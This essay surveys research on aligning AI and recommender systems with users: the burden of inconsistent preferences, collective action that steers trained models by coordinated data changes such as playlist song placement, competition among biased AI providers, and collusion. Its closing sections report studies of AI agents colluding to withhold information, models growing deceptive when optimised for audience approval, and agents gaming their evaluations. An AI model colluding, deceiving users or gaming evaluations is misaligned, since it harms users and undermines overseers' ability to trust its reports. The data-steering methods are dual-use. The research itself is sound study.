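The horror fan controls everything the platform learns about her, but many people spend longer on some content than they would like. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Ali Shirali models such a user as two selves, a deliberate one that decides whether to engage with an item and an impulsive one that decides for how long. The system tries to maximize the time the user spends.

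Suppose a tempting video keeps a user watching for 10 minutes and a useful one for 4, although she values the useful one more. If she engages with every useful video but only a fraction f of the tempting ones, each useful video brings the system 4 minutes and each tempting one brings 10f minutes on average. The system therefore gets more time from useful videos only if 10f is less than 4, so to steer it toward them she must engage with less than 40% of the tempting ones.

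This is enough if the system already knows what kind of user she is. At the start of a session it may not, and its first choice then depends on everyone else. Suppose a share s of users are like her, while the rest engage with whatever they see for the same lengths of time. If the system considers one video at a time, a tempting video brings an average of

10fs + 10(1 − s)

minutes, and a useful one still brings 4. If 80% of users are like her, they must all keep f below 25% for the system to start with useful videos. If fewer than 60% are, it will start with tempting ones even if they refuse every single one.

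### The critical horizon

A user in a small group can still change what she sees later in the session. The other users never refuse a tempting video, so when she refuses one, the system can identify her group and switches to useful videos. But she first gives up the value of the video she refuses. Suppose a tempting video is worth 4 to her and a useful one 5. She loses 4 by refusing the first video, then gets 1 more from each later video than she otherwise would. She breaks even after four more videos, or five in total.

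Like Haghtalab and colleagues, Shirali expresses her patience as a discount factor γ. Her effective horizon, roughly how many videos ahead she plans, is 1/(1 − γ). She refuses the tempting video only if

1/(1 − γ) > r_useful / (r_useful − r_tempting),

where r is what each kind of video is worth to her. The right-hand side is the critical horizon, which is 5 in this example, so γ must be above 0.8.

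A less patient user accepts every tempting video, and the system keeps showing them. Over 20 videos, she gets a total value of 80, while a patient user gets 95. The patient user gives up only the first video, however long the session lasts, but the impatient user loses more with every video. The paper describes users like her as "aligned to the algorithm's objective", even though users move first in this Stackelberg game.

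The critical horizon is longest when the tempting content is almost as good as the useful content. She would have to plan 50 videos ahead if a tempting video were worth 4.9, but only two if it were worth 1.

### Why a small click helps

Now suppose the app adds a "not interested" button, and pressing it takes the user 0.1 units of effort. She can press it for every tempting video and still watch just under 40% of them. The click shows what kind of user she is, so she no longer has to refuse every tempting video. Users who prefer tempting videos have no reason to press the button, because it would bring them useful ones instead.

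She still has to stay below 40%. A system that maximises her time would otherwise keep showing her tempting videos, even if it knew exactly what she wanted.

The first video now brings her an average of 0.4 × 4 − 0.1 = 1.5, instead of nothing. Compared with accepting it, she gives up 2.5 instead of 4, so the critical horizon falls from 5 videos to 3.5. A click that took less effort would shorten the horizon slightly more, but one whose effort exceeded 1.6 would be worse than refusing. The click helps because she can tell the system what she wants separately from deciding what to watch, and the effort of clicking only reduces that benefit.

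These results are mathematical, and the paper doesn't test them on people. They assume that the system knows how each type of user behaves and that users know what each kind of content is worth to them. They also assume that the deliberate self fully controls whether to engage. Someone who opens a video app without thinking may not have that control, and a button helps her only if she remembers to press it.

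### How small can a group be?

A refusal is informative only because other users of the same type refuse too. Users can also agree on a plan and change their data together. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when a fraction of the population does this and a company trains its model on the mixture of altered and ordinary data. The researchers tested their theory on tens of thousands of résumés from a freelancing platform, using a language model that classified skills. After more than 2,000 training runs, they concluded that groups making up a very small fraction of users can exert significant control over a model.

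A small group can succeed because it only has to outweigh the other data that share some rare feature. Suppose an unusual phrase appears in one of every 10,000 résumés. If 0.1% of freelancers add it and all list the same skill, the group supplies about ten in eleven of the résumés with the phrase. An accurate model will learn to predict that skill from the phrase. If the phrase already appeared in a tenth of all résumés, the same group would supply only about 1% of them and have little effect.

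*Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) applies a similar idea to music. In the experiment, fans try to promote a new song by adding it once to each of their playlists. The researchers took a public version of a recommendation model that the streaming service Deezer has used and trained it on a large set of Spotify playlists. They measured success by amplification, the share of other playlists for which the system recommends the song divided by the share of playlists the fans changed. If fans change 0.01% of playlists and the system recommends the song for 0.25% of the others, the amplification is 25.

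Groups with as few as 60 playlists achieved an amplification of up to 25, but only if they chose the position of the song carefully. Putting it in the same position in every playlist had almost no effect. The system recommends only the songs that rank highest for a given playlist, so a little support spread over many different contexts gets a song recommended nowhere. The paper tests two ways to concentrate it:

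- **Before a popular song.** The fans find the song that appears most often in their own playlists and place the new one directly before it. The songs that lead up to a popular song tend to be similar, so the fans' efforts reinforce one another.
- **After a rare song.** Nearly half of the songs in the data appear only once. If a fan places the new song directly after one of these, it becomes the only song that ever follows it.

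The fans can use the popular-song method by pooling their own playlists and counting the songs in them. To find songs that are rare across the whole platform, they need outside information, such as public playlists or streaming counts.

This kind of steering did little damage to the service. Even when groups controlled more than 3% of playlists, fewer than 15% of the recommendations they gained replaced a song that would have been relevant. The artists who lost recommendations varied in popularity, with no sign that any one of them suffered most.

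Fans who want to steer a music recommender have to organise. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that changing a single playlist has little impact, and leaves an app for coordinating participants to future work. A group also benefits from knowing in advance whether it is large enough to have an effect. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) shows how members can pool their data to choose a strategy and estimate its likely effect. It also finds that larger platforms may be more vulnerable, perhaps because the same share of users then has more data to plan with.

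The résumé and playlist experiments both trained models on stored data. On a live service, the company might notice the pattern and filter it out, or listeners might keep skipping the song until the system stopped recommending it.

### Helping or competing with other users

Groups can also use their influence to help others. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) studies a recommender that keeps only the strongest patterns in users' ratings. If a minority's tastes have nothing in common with the majority's, the system may discard the minority's pattern and show minority users popular items they don't like. Majority users can prevent this by giving higher ratings to the items the minority prefers, until the pattern is strong enough for the system to keep. The paper gives conditions under which this improves recommendations for some users without making them worse for anyone. In the video app,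 football fans could help the knitters this way, although each fan would have to overrate some knitting videos.

Real groups are often fragmented, and their goals may conflict. If fans of many artists each promoted their artist's songs, they would compete for the same few places in each list of recommendations. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds on the success of several groups acting on the same classifier. These bounds depend on the size of each group and on how well their goals align, and a group can calculate them with only partial knowledge of the others' sizes and plans.

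## Does competition between imperfectly aligned AI systems protect users?

A user who can't steer one AI system may be able to switch to another. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina and colleagues find that competition protects her if the providers' biases roughly cancel out on average, even though no provider shares her goals.

Suppose a doctor has 100 patients. Half need drug A and half need drug B, but she can't tell which patients need which. Two AI assistants can tell, one owned by the maker of drug A and the other by the maker of drug B. A correct prescription is worth 1 to the doctor and to each assistant, but each assistant also gains 2 whenever she prescribes its owner's drug.

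If we average the two assistants' goals, a correct prescription is worth 1 and a sale of either drug is worth 1. The doctor always prescribes one of the two drugs, so the sale adds the same value whichever she prescribes. Her choices therefore rank the same under the average as under her own goal, even though each assistant would rather sell its own drug than see the patient get the right one.

In general, the averaging condition requires weights w_i that are at least zero and add up to 1, and a constant c, such that

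|Σ w_i U_i(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ α

for every action a and every state of the world y. Here U_i is the utility of provider i, u is the user's utility, and α is the averaging error. The user doesn't need to know the weights, which appear only in the proof.

### Why some provider gains by helping

Suppose the doctor relies on drug A's assistant, which recommends A for the 50 patients who need it and for 30 of those who need B. The table compares this with what would happen if either assistant gave her all its information.

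| Average per patient | Biased advice | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's payoff | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Assistant A's payoff | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Assistant B's payoff | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Average of the two assistants | 1.7 | 2.0 |

Full information raises the assistants' average payoff by 0.3, as much as it raises the doctor's. At least one assistant must therefore gain from providing it. In this example, assistant B does, so the biased advice can't be an equilibrium.

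The proof generalises this argument. In equilibrium, no provider gains by switching to the conversation rule that a perfectly aligned provider would use, so the weighted average of the providers' payoffs would not rise after such a switch. Apart from the constant, that average is within α of the user's utility both before and after the switch. The user therefore does at most 2α worse in equilibrium than with a perfectly aligned provider.

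This reasoning assumes that the outcome would be the same whichever provider switched. If the outcome probabilities could differ by up to δ in total, the user may lose a further δ.

### Three versions of the result

Collina and colleagues prove three versions, which deal with δ in different ways.

| What the user does | What an aligned provider could tell her | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Consults every provider and chooses the best action | Exactly which action is best | 2α |
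| Consults every provider and chooses with some randomness | Roughly how good each action is | 2α + δ |
| Tests the providers, then uses only the best one | No requirement | 2α |

If an aligned provider could tell the user exactly which action is best, she would take that action no matter who told her, so δ is zero. This holds, for example, when a provider can pass on everything it knows.

If the user can learn only roughly how good each action is, a tiny difference between two providers' estimates could change her choice. The paper's model prevents this by making her choice partly random. She reports her beliefs honestly and picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(λv), where v is the action's estimated value. With two actions and λ = 10, this lowers the value she expects by at most 0.07 compared with always picking the action she thinks best. If every estimate is within 0.001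 of the truth, δ is at most 0.04, but if the estimates are only within 0.01, δ can reach 0.49.

The paper also bounds how long she would have to talk to a provider to get such accurate estimates. The bound assumes that what the user knows becomes less useful once she learns what the provider knows, which would be false if each held half of a password. It is also extremely loose: for two actions, it guarantees a loss of at most 0.15 on top of 2α only after on the order of 10²⁶ rounds of conversation. The result shows that approximate information can be enough in principle, but it gives no practical guarantee.

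In the last version, a hospital tries several assistants and then signs a contract with one. If a provider switched to the helpful rule, it would win the contract and the hospital would listen only to it, so the outcome is the same whichever provider switches. The losing providers still care what the hospital does, because a drug maker can lose sales to a rival whose assistant the hospital uses.

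### Variety without competition

Consulting advisers with opposite biases isn't enough if they ignore one another. Collina and colleagues show this with an example in which a judge hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Two thirds of defendants are guilty. The judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. Each lawyer gets the same payoff as the judge if the verdict is the one they want (conviction for the prosecutor, acquittal for the defence lawyer) and 0 otherwise. The lawyers' payoffs therefore always add up to the judge's, so the averaging condition holds exactly after rescaling.

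Suppose each lawyer plans as if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would then convict everyone. The defence lawyer describes all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones as innocent, which is the most he can include before the judge stops believing him. The judge averages 5/3 instead of the 2 she would get with full information, and she could have done equally well by convicting everyone without listening to either lawyer.

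If the prosecutor considered the defence lawyer's strategy, he would no longer stay silent, because even revealing exactly who is guilty would double his payoff from 2/3 to 4/3. He could gain still more by clearing only a few of the innocent defendants, but the defence lawyer would then do better by revealing the rest. When each lawyer responds to the other, the judge gets the full payoff of 2 in every equilibrium. A person who compares several chatbots can therefore count on this protection only if the providers respond to what rival models reveal.

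### Do models' biases average out?

Most of the paper's experiments test the averaging condition and involve no competition. In one, a language model rated 1,000 ethical scenarios while playing an ordinary person with common sense, and these ratings stood in for the user's goals. Another model then rephrased the prompt in 100 ways to create 100 slightly different personas. A similar experiment used films, with real viewers' average ratings as the user's goals.

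With all 100 personas, the best weighted combination had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single persona on the ethics scenarios, and about 75% lower on the films. It used only about 18 personas for ethics and 26 for films. A simple average of the personas did poorly, and on films it was worse than the best single persona. The improvement therefore came from choosing the right weights, since the personas' errors did not cancel on their own.

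The study also compared people's answers to American opinion surveys with those of nine language models. For 50 randomly chosen people on each of four surveys, a weighted combination of models matched a person's answers better than the best single model did.

These results support the idea that a group of models can represent a user's goals better than any one of them. But they measure average error, while the theorem requires a limit on the largest error over all actions and states. A combination that is usually accurate could still be badly wrong about the decision that providers most want to influence. Rephrasing a prompt is also a milder source of disagreement than the commercial interests of rival companies.

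### Simulated competition

Only one experiment tests what happens in equilibrium. It simulates the version in which the user picks a single provider, with up to six providers and a few possible states and actions. Some payoffs were invented, and others came from film ratings, with each provider given the tastes of one genre's fans.

Each provider first offered the advice that suited it best. The user chose the most useful offer, and the other providers then took turns making offers that were better for both her and themselves than her current one. This continued until no provider could make such an offer. The researchers also searched for the worst equilibrium for the user.

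The user's utility never fell below the theoretical minimum, and in a few cases equalled it. Since the minimum is proven, this mainly confirms that the simulation was correct. The more informative results are that she usually did better than the minimum, and that moving from one provider to two helped her significantly in most cases. In about a quarter of the groups based on film ratings, the bidding left her better off than the worst equilibrium would have. The simulated providers were tables of payoffs, not companies or language models competing for customers.

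### When every provider has the same bias

Averaging can't remove a bias that all providers share. Suppose that 20 of the doctor's 100 patients need no drug, 40 need A and 40 need B, and that both assistants earn a commission of 2 on any prescription. They tell her which drug to choose but not which patients need none. An assistant that revealed that a patient needed no drug would gain 1 for the correct decision but lose the commission of 2, so neither does. The doctor makes the correct decision for 80 of her 100 patients, and adding more assistants with the same commission wouldn't help.

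Full honesty is an equilibrium here too, because neither assistant could hide anything that the other revealed. But both do better by staying silent, so a market of providers with identical interests may help users no more than a single adviser would. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies a lone adviser who wants a user to answer "yes" to as many yes-or-no questions as possible. The advice that best serves the adviser can raise the user's number of correct answers by at most half, and not at all if the questions are unrelated.

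The averaging condition isn't always necessary. If each assistant earned 2 only from its own maker's drug, both would still prefer prescribing a drug to prescribing nothing, and α would be too large for the theorem to guarantee anything. But each assistant would gain by exposing unnecessary prescriptions of its rival's drug, so the doctor would learn the truth anyway.

Biases can also be accidental. If each developer tries to match the user's goals and misses in a random direction, the average of many models will be close to those goals. Collina and colleagues give a formula for how many models are enough. With ten actions and ten states, 415 independent models are enough to be 95% sure that the averaging error is at most 0.1. The formula is conservative, so fewer may be enough, but only a few companies build leading models, and their mistakes are probably not independent.

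*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures as possible causes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated among more accurate models, even when the models come from different companies. If this trend continues, better models may provide less of the variety that the theorem requires.

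Jo (2026) shows in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that estimates of excess agreement between models can change drastically with the definition of independence and the choice of models and questions. For example, two models that both miss only the hardest questions will make correlated errors even if they share no bias. Shared forecasting errors also don't imply shared interests, since two companies can make the same factual mistakes and still want to sell different products. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that differences in maker and architecture are weak evidence that models are independent, and that an audit should compare how the models behave.

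### Many users with different goals

The original theorem covers only one user. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends it to many users and finds that the result depends on whether providers can give each user a different model.

Suppose two investors want to know which of 20 shares will rise. Picking the right one is worth 1, and staying out of the market is worth 0.1, which is better than guessing. One provider gains 1/3 if the first investor picks correctly and 2/3 if the second stays out. The other provider has the same payoffs with the investors swapped. If each provider must offer the same model to everyone, informing one investor informs both, so a provider that informed them would gain 1/3 and lose 2/3. Both providers therefore reveal nothing, and each investor gets 0.1. With personalised models, each provider informs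 the investor it wants to succeed, so both investors get 1.

Personalisation gives a single firm more power to steer people, but it can protect them when firms compete. If a new user arrives whose goals don't fit the averaging condition, existing users keep their guarantee with personalised models but can lose it when everyone shares one model. With either kind of model, the guarantee covers only what an aligned provider could do with information that all the relevant providers have, so a company can still withhold something that only it knows.

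Collina and colleagues tested this on survey data, treating demographic groups as users and language models as providers. Adding models improved the fit, but some groups remained harder to represent than others. Among political groups, people who described themselves as very conservative were consistently the hardest to represent. Competition could therefore protect some users less well than others, even with many models.

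### Could providers collude?

In equilibrium, no provider can gain by acting alone, but providers might still agree to withhold information. With a single user, the averaging condition limits the harm from such an agreement. If every provider preferred the agreement to what an aligned provider would do, the weighted average of their utilities would also be higher under it, so the agreement could lower the user's utility by at most 2α. Providers may still collude over things they all want, such as higher subscription prices, because such shared interests violate the condition.

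Collusion is a greater threat when there are several users. In the investment example, each provider earns 1/3 when they compete with personalised models, but each would earn 2/3 if they agreed to tell users nothing.

Experiments on pricing suggest that AI agents can sustain such agreements under some conditions. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that adding competitors or pairing patient agents with impatient ones disrupted collusion. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one did not disrupt it, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), agents learned to coordinate stably once the researchers optimised their prompts. These agents were setting prices, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about withholding information.

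### Users who can't judge what they are offered

The theorems assume that users know how useful each provider's model is to them. When users can judge only how appealing a message sounds, competition may reward deception. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts preferred by simulated audiences. Harmful behaviour increased in nine of ten comparisons, although the models were told to remain truthful.

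The share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for one model and fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for the other, the only decrease. Misleading sales pitches remained rare, rising from 2.3% to 2.6% for the model that gained most sales. In a test with real people, that model's new pitches won 520 of 925 comparisons with its old ones.

The audiences in this experiment chose between messages without experiencing the consequences. A doctor who can see whether her patients recover has better evidence, and a hospital could test assistants on past cases with known outcomes. These checks work less well when results take years to appear or when a user makes a decision only once.

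Competition may not give users the best result even when they judge quality correctly. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (2022) models two platforms that learn from their users' data, so the benefit of joining one depends on how many others use it. Competition guarantees each user at least what the best algorithm could achieve with one user's data, which may be far less than it could achieve with everyone's. The market can have several equilibria, some much better for users than others.

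### Models that change after the user has chosen

A provider could also win a contract with a helpful model and then replace it with a more biased one. The theorems exclude this by assuming that providers commit to a conversation rule. Collina and colleagues argue that this is realistic for models with fixed weights, which are slow and expensive to train. But a company can change a model's instructions, or the filters around it, much more quickly. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that models which remember and adapt may need a theory closer to cheap talk, where no one commits.

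The user might instead be able to commit to a rule for acting on advice. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) studies several advisers who each know only part of the truth, such as professors who recommend their own students for the same job. It proves that the person they advise can make honesty an equilibrium by committing to a suitable, partly random rule. A hospital could similarly announce how it will respond to conflicting recommendations, but it would have to keep to that rule.

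### Harm to people outside the market

Competition for users gives providers no reason to avoid harming anyone else. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) examines a related problem in an economy where firms' AI agents divert computing power from useful work to tasks such as gaming their evaluations. Diversion reduces the amount of useful AI work, so firms need fewer workers and wages fall. This makes the remaining AI work more profitable, so agents that care partly about profit have a reason to divert less.

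However, diversion also raises the risk of a loss that affects every firm. This risk reduces the expected profit from useful work but not the reward for gaming the evaluations, so the agents divert more. The economy can then have one equilibrium with little diversion and another with a lot. When Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, their central estimates implied a single equilibrium with relatively little diversion. Those estimates are guesses, and the models' more pessimistic scenarios implied much larger losses.
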